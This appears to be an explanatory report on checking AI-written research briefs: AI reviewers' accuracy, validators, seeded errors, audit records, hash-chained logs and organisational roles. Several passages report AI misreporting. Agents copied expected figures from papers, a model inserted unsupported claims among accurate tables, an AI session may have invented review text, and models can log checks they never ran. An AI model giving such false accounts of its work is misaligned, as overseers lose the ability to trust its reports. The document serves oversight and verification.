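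The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. The most common was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. For example, a GPT-5.2 review criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because physicists at CERN keep such material internal and nobody expects authors to release it. Other frequent problems were excessive demands and claims that something was missing when the paper contained it. A Claude Opus 4.5 review criticized a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described its correction and gave the equation.

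The AI reviewers were strongest in work that people find tedious, such as checking statistical assumptions and reading code. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's main formula with its code and found that a reader could not tell which version the authors had used. The expert was impressed and admitted rarely reading the code because it takes too long.

Kim and colleagues then tested other models, with an AI judge in place of the scientists. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 94 per cent but made only 27 per cent of the humans' best criticisms. Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 71 per cent and made 39 per cent of them. These precision figures are far higher than those in Song's *Cross-Context Review*, which counted an objection as correct only if it matched a planted error.

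### Objections that change nothing

A reviewer can also find a serious fault and still recommend the work. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write research papers around invented results. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed them. The researchers set the pass mark so that the panel would accept real submissions to a large machine-learning conference at about the conference's own rate. Papers that claimed extraordinary improvements passed 67 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent with a slightly lower pass mark.

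The reviewers had noticed some of the problems, but o3 still gave a passing score to between 26 and 52 per cent of the papers whose integrity it had questioned, depending on the method of deception. In a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, telling the reviewers to look for fabrication raised the share that drew a warning from 57 to 86 per cent, but it also raised the share that passed from 28 to 44 per cent. When o3 only had to detect fabrication, without writing a review, it flagged 98 per cent of the fabricated papers and 84 per cent of the real ones.

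These models are old and saw only the finished papers, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current model with access to the data would perform. But the mismatch between objections and scores is still a reason not to average reviewers' scores. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a paper with an integrity warning not pass unless a senior reviewer overrides it. The agency can apply the same rule to any objection that could change the decision, so that only a ruling with stated reasons can remove it, however favourable the rest of the review is.

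Another reason to avoid overall scores is that polished writing can affect them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, by Liu and colleagues, cites an experiment in which changing a paper's rhetoric but not its content changed the scores AI reviewers gave it.

### Objections about calculations

Rerunning a calculation can settle an objection to it. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with such checks. At seven "AI replication games" in 2024, 288 researchers in 103 teams had seven hours to reproduce results from social science papers, find errors in the code and propose further tests. The organisers randomly assigned each team to work without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or with ChatGPT in the lead and little human input.

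Teams without AI reproduced 94 per cent of the results, AI-assisted teams 91 per cent and AI-led teams 37 per cent. The teams without AI also found significantly more major coding errors than the AI-assisted teams, so an assistant can make people worse at finding major errors, which is the most important task here. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI-led teams had particular trouble with code that mishandled the data because of a conceptual mistake.

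AI agents have since become much better at reproducing results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Working alone, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 got 93.4 per cent right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1 per cent. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write new analysis code for 48 papers. For the three best agents, more than 85 per cent of the results had the same sign as the original, and more than 70 per cent fell within its 95 per cent confidence interval.

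Neither study's results can be compared directly with the 37 per cent from the replication games. Both studies used papers whose results people had already reproduced, apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks in the first study. They also measured whether agents could repeat an analysis, which is easier than finding out that it was wrong.

Both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks, for which data or code was missing, when they had only the available files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code recognised 63 per cent and Codex 90 per cent, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. The health agency should therefore hide both the gatherer's answer and the challenger's from any AI agent it asks to recalculate a disputed figure.

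### Reply, test and ruling

The gatherer answers each objection in writing, either accepting it and proposing a correction or disputing it with evidence cited to its exact place in the source. A general defence of the brief does not count as a reply.

Replies to objections matter because challengers also make mistakes. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a project that used AI to reproduce papers from a major conference. The organisers withdrew one claim of error after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. In other cases, the authors confirmed errors and corrected their papers.

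The validator then tests the objections one at a time. The validator should be someone who wrote neither the brief nor the objection, or a model in a fresh session. The validator receives the objection, the disputed claim, the sources and the whole brief, and records whether the fault is real and whether it would change the recommendation before reading the gatherer's reply. The validator can revise either answer after reading the reply, but both versions stay on file.

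The adjudicator reads all this, then upholds the objection, rejects it or marks it unresolved, giving reasons each time. Here are three rulings on the triage brief.

| Objection | Gatherer's reply | Validator's finding | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits also fell by 14 minutes at a hospital without the tool | The new clinic may have taken more patients from that hospital | Both falls are real, and no arrival figures support the reply | Upheld. The brief must stop attributing the fall to the tool |
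| The evidence does not give waits for urgent patients separately | Study 17 does, in its appendix | The appendix contains the figures | Rejected |
| The version on sale is newer than the one in the studies | The supplier describes the changes as minor | Nobody has test results for the new version | Unresolved |

The third objection goes to the director, with both arguments and a note of what would settle it. The director might ask the supplier for test results, run a trial or accept the risk. The adjudicator should not make that choice by quietly rejecting an objection that nobody could prove.

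Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, similarly distinguishes a fault from a gap. An AI agent writes out each step of a proof in detail and marks it verified, flawed or open. It can mark a step as flawed only if it finds a specific fault, such as a false statement or a theorem applied where it does not hold. It must then check that the fault is more than a quibble. If the agent cannot complete a step but finds no such fault, the step stays open.

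In a test on 21 proofs, Sun's agent rejected all 10 invalid ones, while a model that judged each proof as a whole rejected 8. With only 10 invalid proofs, the agent's true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent. The agent also failed to verify three valid proofs because it lacked conventions that specialists take for granted. One of these proofs relied on a property that specialists in its field assume every group has. For the same reason, the agency's validator should ask an emergency doctor before upholding an objection about how hospitals normally work.

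### Separating the search from the test

OSVerify, the system described in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, gives the best evidence that a separate validator is worthwhile. It reviews solutions to math problems in two stages. First, an error proposer reads the whole solution, then rereads it in progressively smaller pieces with the full text always available. The proposer should find as many possible errors as it can, since false reports do little harm at this stage.

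A validator then examines each proposed error and classifies it as unreal, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times, and the solution gets the score

rejection score = the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one proposed error received.

OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Taking the highest share instead of the average makes sense because a single real error invalidates a proof, however many imaginary ones the proposer also suggested.

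The method assumes that confirming an error is easier than finding one. The researchers tested this on research-level proofs with gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak open model. Its AUROC was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged single proposed errors, where 0.5 is chance.

They then measured what share of invalid solutions each method rejected when it could wrongly reject at most 5 per cent of valid ones. On the research-level proofs, a vote among 16 judgments of the whole solution rejected 35.9 per cent of the invalid ones, and OSVerify rejected 58.0 per cent. Training the validator on examples of real and false errors raised this to 62.3 per cent. On university competition problems, the figures were 38.4, 70.4 and 89.6 per cent, in the same order.

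The saving for a human expert follows from

solutions read for each valid one found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − s) ÷ (p(1 − f)),

where p is the share of solutions that are valid, s is the share of invalid ones that the system rejects, and f is the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. If one solution in ten is valid and f is 5 per cent, the expert reads about 7.1 research-level proofs for each valid one with voting, and about 5.0 with OSVerify.

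These results probably overstate how well both methods work, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested on. The sets were also small. The research-level set contained only 35 valid proofs, so the 5 per cent limit allowed just one wrong rejection. A mathematician can usually establish whether a proposed error breaks a proof, but two doctors may reasonably disagree about how much a weakness in a study matters.

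### Votes and debates

An agency with several AI reviewers might prefer to let them vote, or debate until they agree. In a debate, several copies of a model read and answer one another's arguments. OSVerify compared these options using gpt-oss-120b on 200 solutions to hard competition problems, 163 of them invalid.

| Method | Invalid solutions rejected, with no valid one lost | Invalid solutions rejected, with up to 5% of valid ones lost |
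|---|---|---|
| Vote on the whole solution | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Debates, then a vote | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| Debates to find errors, then a validator | 80.8% | 84.6% |
| OSVerify's own proposer and validator | 83.2% | 84.7% |

Debate did better than a simple vote, and adding a validator improved it further, but OSVerify did at least as well without any debate. The main benefit seems to come from testing each named error separately. This is a single comparison on one kind of problem, so it is weak evidence about debates over a policy brief.

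In the researchers' tests on whole solutions, extra votes gave a steadier estimate of what the model tended to conclude but eventually stopped improving the decisions. A panel of different models may also add little, as Kohli found with nine judges.

OSVerify counts votes only on whether a particular error is real and serious. The health agency could likewise run the validator several times on the objection about the neighbouring hospital, and send the objection to a person if the answers differ. It should not ask five models whether the brief is good and accept the majority view.

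### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

The agency can calculate a challenger's precision from the adjudicator's rulings, but it needs seeded errors to estimate recall. Someone outside the review copies the brief, plants errors in the copy and keeps a sealed list of them. The errors should resemble those gatherers make, such as a figure from the wrong column or "reduces" in place of "may reduce". The agency can also remove an unfavourable study from the copy and see whether the challenger finds it.

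Suppose a challenger finds 14 of 20 seeded errors, a recall of 70 per cent, and also finds 7 real errors that nobody had planted. If the real errors are as easy to find as the seeded ones, then

real errors still in the brief ≈ errors found × (1 − recall) ÷ recall,

which is 7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 3. But 20 seeded errors give only a rough estimate of recall. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 46 to 88 per cent, so the number of remaining errors could be anywhere from one to eight, even before allowing for luck in how many real errors the challenger happened to find.

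Planted errors in arguments can be hard to spot. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained a small model to review papers while logging which claims it judged supported, weak or invalid. The model found 27 per cent of the logical errors that researchers had planted in papers, and the best competing system found 21 per cent. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott reached 99 per cent with a much stronger model and one error per paper, so recall depends heavily on the reviewer and the test. The agency should therefore test its own reviewers on its own kind of brief.

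Validators need testing too. The agency can give a validator a mix of 20 objections that past adjudicators upheld and 20 that they rejected, without the rulings. A validator that keeps 18 of the first group and 4 of the second would match the 90 and 20 per cent rates in the worked example. Whoever runs these tests must make sure that the copy with planted errors never reaches the director.

### When a reviewer finds nothing

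When a review raises no objections, readers can't tell from that alone whether the brief is sound, the reviewer missed its faults, or the reviewer barely looked. Fang and colleagues cite studies in which AI reviewers accepted authors' claims without scrutiny or overlooked inconsistencies between claims and results.

Even careful reviewers can repeatedly miss an error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one that affected three places in the proof. Liu worked on both the proof and OSVerify and chose the example, so it does not show how often OSVerify finds errors that other checks miss.

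How much a clean review should reassure the agency depends on the reviewer's recall:

chance of a serious fault after a clean review = q(1 − r) ÷ (q(1 − r) + 1 − q),

where q is the chance before the review and r is the probability that the reviewer would have found the fault. The formula assumes that the adjudicator has rejected any false objections. If the agency thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a serious fault, a clean review by a challenger with 70 per cent recall reduces it to 7 per cent. With the 27 per cent recall of *ProReviewer*, the chance falls only to 15 per cent.

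A reviewer who finds nothing should list the searches they ran, the tables they opened and the rival explanations they considered. This list can contain mistakes. When people audited the log entries that *ProReviewer* cited in its reviews, they found that 87.2 per cent were faithful to the paper under review. Planting a few errors in the work gives the agency a check that is harder to fool, provided the reviewer cannot tell which errors were planted.

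### When to stop

Each round of review leaves fewer errors to find, but the number of sound claims that the challenger could wrongly object to hardly changes. The table continues the worked example, assuming that the adjudicator rules correctly, the gatherer fixes every error identified in an upheld objection, and the challenger is equally likely to find any remaining error.

| Round | Wrong claims at the start | True objections after validation | False objections after validation | Precision |
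|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 78% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 55% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 30% |

By the third round, most of the objections that reach the adjudicator are false. If the adjudicator wrongly upholds half of the false ones, the gatherer will damage about one sound claim while repairing about one wrong one, so the round achieves nothing. Real reviews probably reach this point sooner, because the errors that survive the first round tend to be ones the challenger has trouble seeing. A second round is therefore more useful with a different challenger or a different question.

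Sun's agent has explicit stopping rules. It accepts a proof when it has verified every step, and rejects it when it confirms a flaw or makes five consecutive attempts without progress. The last rule suits mathematics, where an unproved step leaves the theorem unproved. A health agency often has to act on incomplete evidence, so an objection that nobody can resolve should go to the director instead of automatically blocking the brief.

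The agency can stop the review once every objection that bears on the director's two limits has a ruling and a new challenger who has done well at catching seeded errors finds nothing else that would change the recommendation. Otherwise, it should stop at the deadline or after three rounds, whichever comes first, and pass along any unresolved objections. If an objection upheld in the last round changed the recommendation, the director should extend the deadline or postpone the purchase.

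## Recording the checks so that they can be audited

Suppose the health agency buys the triage tool for adults. A year later, an auditor asks how the agency knew that the tool gives too low a priority to only 4.1 per cent of adults. The analyst who checked the figure has left, and the AI session used in the check is closed. If the agency kept only a ledger row marked "verified", the auditor must either trust it or repeat the whole check. With a full verification record, the auditor could examine the original check instead.

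### What an outsider must be able to follow

Financial auditors have a clear test for such records. Under *AS 1215*, the documentation standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, the record must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions, and find out who did and reviewed the work, and when. The latest version of the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026. The UK edition of the international standard, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), sets nearly the same test. The reader in both tests is an expert, so the record need not explain basic methods. For the triage brief, that reader could be an analyst from another health agency who knows how to read a clinical study.

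Both standards require only that the outsider can understand the work, but the details they call for usually make it possible to repeat it. In one of the PCAOB's examples, the auditor records that a sample began with invoice 452 and took every 40th invoice after that, so someone else can pull the same invoices. A note that "we checked a sample of the claims" would not allow this. An AI checker may give a different answer the second time, so the outsider needs its original answer as well as its instructions.

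The record of a check should contain more than a tick on a checklist. The PCAOB's commentary on its standard explains that auditors should back up initialled steps with proper documentation. A spoken explanation can clarify a written record but cannot replace it. Asking an AI model afterwards how it checked a claim is the closest equivalent to a spoken explanation, but the reply is newly generated text, and the model may no longer have any record of the check in its context.

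Auditors must also keep evidence that contradicts their conclusions, and a team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should document the disagreement. The health agency therefore keeps rejected objections on file with those the adjudicator upheld.

The Financial Reporting Council warns that records made after the work are likely to be less accurate. UK auditors have 60 days from the date of their report to assemble the final file. The PCAOB has cut the US limit from 45 days to 14, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. After the deadline, nobody may delete anything from the file, and anyone who adds to it must record their name, the date and the reason. The agency could close its own record on the day the director decides, then apply the same rule to deletions and additions.

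### Eleven fields

The claim ledger already holds some of what the outsider needs. A full record for one check has these fields:

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Claim | What exact wording did someone check? |
| Frozen version | Which version of the brief contained it? |
| Source and locator | Where should the evidence be? |
| Method | What did the checker do, and in what order? |
| Checker and model version | Who or what did the check, and did they have any part in the brief? |
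| Instructions given | What did the checker know, and what question did they have to answer? |
| Raw output | What did the checker find, before anyone summarised it? |
| Result | Did the claim pass or fail, or did the check itself break down? |
| Objection and reply | Who disputed the claim or the result, and what answer did they get? |
| Waiver and its author | Who allowed the agency to skip a required check, and why? |
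| Items not checked | What could still be wrong? |

The last two fields are the easiest to leave out, because they record work that nobody did. UK auditors who depart from a requirement must document their reasons and explain how they met its aim in another way, and a waiver should include the same information. Without a list of unchecked items, a reader may assume that someone checked everything.

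### The record for row 58

Here is an invented record for row 58, the claim that used the adult figure for all patients. An AI model in a fresh session did the first check, and an analyst confirmed its reading. The two columns show the failed check and the check of the correction.

| Field | 10 March | 12 March |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The tool gave too low a priority to 4.1 per cent of all patients | The tool gave too low a priority to 6.8 per cent of all patients |
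| Frozen version | Brief, version 1 | Brief, version 2 |
| Source and locator | Study 23, copy saved 4 March; page 9, table 3, row "Priority too low", second column | Same copy, table and row; column "All patients" |
| Method | Answered a question from the study before seeing the claim, then compared the two | Repeated all five checks and recalculated the percentage from the table's counts |
| Checker and model version | Model B, version 4.2, in a fresh session; confirmed by R. Khan, who had no part in the brief | R. Khan |
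| Instructions given | "What share of all patients in Study 23 received too low a priority? Give the page, table, row and column." | "Run the five checks on the new row 58." |
| Raw output | "6.8 per cent. Page 9, table 3, row 'Priority too low', column 'All patients'." | "41 of 1,000 adults and 61 of 500 children. 102 ÷ 1,500 = 6.8 per cent." |
| Result | Failed: the second column covers only adults | Passed |
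| Objection and reply | Khan: wrong column. Gatherer, 11 March: accepted; row 58 corrected, and row 101 added for adults | None |
| Waiver and its author | None | D. Lund, senior analyst, waived recalculation from patient records, because the study's authors have not released them and the published counts give the same figure |
| Items not checked | Whether the study is sound, because the claim had already failed | The study's appendix, which is missing from the saved copy |

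Khan does not overwrite the first column when the claim passes. The failed check shows why the brief now recommends the tool only for adults instead of for everyone. Later readers can also see from it that this gatherer has confused the columns of a table before.

### What happened to the Cross-Context Review records

Missing raw output changed the findings of a study described earlier, Song's comparison of reviews in fresh sessions with a model's reviews of its own work. An AI session had run the reviews and copied the results into structured files without keeping the reviewing model's original output. When Song reused the files for a later study, an audit found that the script that wrote them already contained, word for word, 92 per cent of the findings from the third run of the single self-review.

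The session may have pasted genuine reviews into the script, or it may have edited or made up the text. The original output would have shown which, but nobody had saved it, so Song excluded the run.

The excluded run had an F1 of 19.4 per cent, compared with 25.7 and 28.6 per cent for the other two runs of the same kind of review. Leaving it out raised the average for self-review and removed two of the fresh session's three statistically significant leads, with 0.05 as the usual threshold:

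| Fresh session compared with | p with the run | p without it |
|---|---|---|
| Second self-review | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Fresh session with the original request | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| Single self-review | 0.043 | 0.26 |

The middle row changed even though the excluded run contributed nothing to that comparison. Three tests give three chances of a lucky result, so Song adjusted the p-values with Holm's method. It multiplies the smallest by three, the next by two and the largest by one, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. The published figures imply an unadjusted p of about 0.0285 for the middle comparison. With the doubtful run included, this was the largest of the three, so it was only raised to 0.043 to match the value before it. Without the run, the single self-review had the largest p, so the method doubled 0.0285 to 0.057, which means that one unverifiable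 set of files had affected two conclusions.

Song deserves credit for publishing a correction that weakened the paper's argument. But the remaining self-reviews and fresh-session reviews also lack raw output, and Song describes them as unverified. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp, so an auditor cannot tell from the files when each review took place.

The audit covered all 900 sessions in Song's follow-up study and found other gaps. Fourteen calls to outside models had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, and the scoring program had counted them as reviews that found no errors. Eight of the 14 came from one of the ten review conditions, so the mistake would have made that condition look worse than it was. A result field therefore needs separate entries for "found nothing" and "did not run". The files also listed the model Song had requested but had no record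 confirming which model answered.

Song then checked every citation in the first paper. That paper had credited Tsui with finding that the self-correction blind spot grew from 45.2 to 79.2 per cent as tasks became more complex, but Tsui's paper does not contain those figures. Anyone who had tried to fill in a locator for that claim would have found the error.

### Receipts for AI answers

Each answer from an AI system can also come with records of this kind. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) distinguishes a citation, which only claims that a document supports a statement, from a receipt, which points to an exact place in a frozen file where a third party can test that claim.

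Sánchez asked six leading models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Each model was 4 to 18 percentage points less accurate when it had to search the whole folder than when it had only the relevant documents. The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When they searched the whole folder, 72 per cent of the wrong answers they rated had a confidence of 80 or more. That share fell to about half when Sánchez provisionally rescored the answers, but even then, a confidence rating is a poor substitute for a record of the check.

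An incident during the writing of the paper shows why each claim needs its own receipt. Claude Fable 5, which was helping Sánchez, presented accurate tables from the result files alongside three unsupported claims about the study's design. The tone gave no sign that these claims were false, and Sánchez confirmed the problem only by opening the source documents. A checker who tested only the tables and trusted the text around them would have missed it.

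Sánchez also audited the program that had marked the answers. It tended to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Before choosing which answers to review by hand, Sánchez wrote a sampling plan and computed its hash, so that anyone could detect a later change to the plan. Sánchez then judged 84 answers without seeing which model had produced them or how the program had marked them.

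A receipt is useful only if the reader can open the document and run any software involved. By that standard, the evidence for the Fable 5 incident is weak for most readers, because only reviewers who ask for the full transcript can see it. Sánchez did not test whether asking models for receipts makes their answers more accurate.

### What the technical tools prove

An agency with many records needs a consistent way to link them. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, provides one. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its data model, which has three core types. Dublin Core, an organisation that develops standards for describing documents, summarises an entity as a physical, digital or conceptual thing with fixed aspects. The saved copy of Study 23 and version 1 of the brief are entities. An activity, such as the check on 10 March, happens over time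 and uses or produces entities. An agent bears responsibility for an activity and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Khan and Model B are agents.

The record can then show that the check used Study 23, that Khan was responsible for the check, and that version 2 of the brief derives from version 1. If a journal retracts Study 23, a program can follow these links to every conclusion that depends on it. A PROV record does not prove these relationships, since anyone can enter a false link.

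The hash that the agency computes when it freezes a file shows whether anyone has changed that file since. A hash-chained log extends this to a series of entries by calculating

hash of an entry = H(text of the entry, hash of the previous entry),

where H is the hash function. The example below uses invented four-character hashes. Real ones are much longer, often 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
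|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 March: row 58 failed | 0000 | 5d2a |
| 2 | 11 March: gatherer corrected row 58 | 5d2a | c81f |
| 3 | 12 March: row 58 passed | c81f | 09be |

Suppose someone later changes "failed" to "passed" in the first entry. That entry's hash might become e47b, which no longer matches the 5d2a recorded in the second entry. Whoever controls the whole log can hide the change by recalculating all three hashes in a fraction of a second. The agency should therefore send the latest hash, 09be, to an outsider such as its external auditor on 12 March. A rewritten log would end in a different hash from the one the outsider holds. The outsider's copy proves that the log existed in that form by 12 March, but not that its entries were true.

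A digital signature shows whose key was used to approve a file. Khan signs the result with a secret key, and anyone can test the signature with the matching public key. The open system in-toto uses signatures this way to protect the steps by which developers build software. The project owner lists the steps and whose key may sign each one. A program then confirms that the right keys signed each step and that the files did not change between steps. The agency could likewise require every check to be signed with a key that the gathering agents do not hold. A signature proves only that the signer had Khan's key, so an AI agent that can use the key can approve its own work.

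PRISMA, a reporting guideline for systematic reviews, includes a flow diagram that shows how many papers a search found, how many the reviewers excluded at each stage and why, and how many remained. The agency could draw a similar diagram for its claims. Of the 100 claims in version 1, a person ran all five checks on the 10 that the recommendation depended on and on a random sample of 30 others. The remaining 60 had only automatic checks. The diagram would show the director that no person compared those 60 with their sources. Readers can use the diagram to confirm that the numbers add up, but they have to look at individual records to judge whether the checks were done well.

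### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must also log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Another article generally requires at least two people to separately confirm such a match before anyone acts on it.

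These rules do not apply yet. An amendment signed on 8 July 2026 and published in EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

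Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so if the health agency is in the EU, the tool it wants to buy would probably count as high-risk. If a tool is already in use before the rules start, the obligations generally apply only once its design changes significantly. But suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

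*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the company that supplies the tool to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use such a system. US auditors, by comparison, must keep their documentation for seven years.

None of this would give the agency a verification record for its brief. The Act's logs would show what the triage tool did with patients, but not whether anyone had checked the evidence for buying it. The research agents that wrote the brief are probably not high-risk systems, so the Act would not require logs of their searches either. The agency needs its own rule, such as keeping the record while it uses the tool and several years afterwards.

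### False records, wasted time and private data

A complete record can still be false. In April 2016, the PCAOB's staff issued an alert about auditors improperly altering their documentation in connection with inspections (Center for Audit Quality, *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle*, 2016). An outsider who already holds the log's latest hash can easily detect such changes, but the hash does not help if the record was false from the beginning.

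Repeating some of the checks helps an auditor find out whether they were done. Suppose a checker marked all 100 claims as passed without opening a source, and 10 of them are wrong. An auditor who repeats 20 checks at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong claim. Repeating the check on a correct claim won't reveal that the checker skipped it, because the claim passes either way. A wrong claim marked as passed could also be a careful checker's mistake, so the auditor should look at the raw output too.

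A language model can write "Opened Study 23, page 9, table 3: passed" without opening anything, and a reader can't tell from the entry whether it did. As with the search log, software should therefore write the entries and store them where the model cannot edit them. In the system built by Sun and colleagues, a program links each claim about an agent's actions to a recorded tool call by recalculating a hash. But such a log proves only that the model opened the file. Asking the model for a value before showing it the claim, as in the first check of row 58, gives better evidence that it read the right column.

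Keeping records takes time that people could spend on checking. If each full record took four minutes to write, 100 of them would take almost seven hours. The agency could write full records only for the ten claims that the recommendation depends on, and let software fill in the dates, versions and outputs for the other 90. If a person then spent half a minute on each of those, the total would be 85 minutes. The Financial Reporting Council similarly considers it neither necessary nor practicable for auditors to document every matter they consider, and lets them discard superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. A model's raw output is still worth keeping, because storing it costs almost nothing and Song's audit shows how much can depend on it.

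Raw output may also contain patients' details or a supplier's confidential test results. The agency can keep the full record in a restricted store and publish a version that replaces the sensitive parts with their hashes. But a plain hash does not hide a short piece of information. There are only about 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly and see which one matches. The agency can prevent this by adding a long random number to the information before hashing it and keeping that number in the restricted store.

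The same method lets the agency delete a patient's data when privacy law requires it, without breaking the chain. The agency can erase the data and the random number and leave the hash in the log. Nobody can check the deleted evidence again, so the agency should add an entry stating what kind of data it deleted, when, and under which rule.

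## Assigning the roles in an organisation

The health agency's checker, R. Khan, can work carefully and still have no effect if the manager who wants the triage tool also decides whether Khan is promoted. The agency has to decide whom the checker reports to, who can overrule a failed check, and how much time to spend on checking. Banks, governments and medical researchers have written quite different rules on these questions.

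### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on controlling errors in these models. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get a model changed. According to the guidance, effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence.

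The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the OCC and a third regulator on 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7. Under the new guidance, challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. Barings' internal auditors lacked that standing in 1994, when the bank ignored their advice about Nick Leeson.

The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It treats the rigour of a review as more important than the validators' place on the organisation chart. That is reasonable, because a separate department cannot challenge a model it does not understand. But the guidance also mentions conflicts of interest between model developers and validators, so reporting lines still matter.

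A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators planned to request information about banks' use of these systems. On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework that its examiners may use when reviewing them. The framework follows an executive order in calling AI "super intelligence", a term that also covers ordinary AI.

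The OCC (2026) suggests basing controls on the consequences of a failure rather than the sophistication of the technology. A simple program that can make payments may need closer supervision than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of supervision. A human in the loop approves each output before the bank uses it, while a human on the loop monitors the system and can step in. The checker's job on a research brief resembles only the first.

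The framework creates no new requirements for banks. State regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, have their own guide. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for AI inspections in September. A bank whose AI agents write its credit reports can therefore expect questions about who checks them, but neither the federal guidance nor the OCC's framework requires it to appoint a separate checker.

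### Analysts and assurers in the British government

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British government's guide to producing reliable analysis, defines four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it, and an approver scrutinises the work of the analyst and assurer. One person may take several roles on a quick job, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. Analysts still test their own work first, and the assurer reviews those tests and adds others.

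At the health agency, the director would be the commissioner, the team running the AI agents would be the analyst, and Khan would be the assurer. D. Lund, the senior analyst, could be the approver. None of the four is a challenger, so the agency would have to add one.

The riskier and more complex the work, the more independent the assurer is from the analyst, up to an external auditor. If there isn't time for every check, the analyst starts with the greatest risks and tells the commissioner what remains. An assurance statement then records the known limitations, so that nobody mistakes a rushed analysis for a fully checked one.

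Finding a qualified assurer can be difficult. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, has a small team that reviews a sample of analysis from across the department. Other departments can exchange reviewers or hire them. The energy department trains staff on a model with planted errors, and the agency might use seeded errors in a similar way to test its reviewers.

Quality assurance can still miss errors, as it did with a mistake in the Department for Education's school funding allocations for 2024–25. The department investigated the cause, then commissioned and published an independent review. The reviewer praised the team for taking responsibility, which matters because staff who expect punishment for errors have a reason to hide them.

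### Intelligence, medical evidence and face recognition

Analysts in American intelligence agencies can take complaints about bias or political pressure to an Analytic Ombuds instead of their supervisor. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out this role and the agencies' common standards for analysis. Congress required ODNI to put someone in charge of analytic quality after the intelligence failures before the 2001 terrorist attacks and the Iraq war. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the agencies adopted the common standards in 2007, and the director approved them again in 2015 and 2023.

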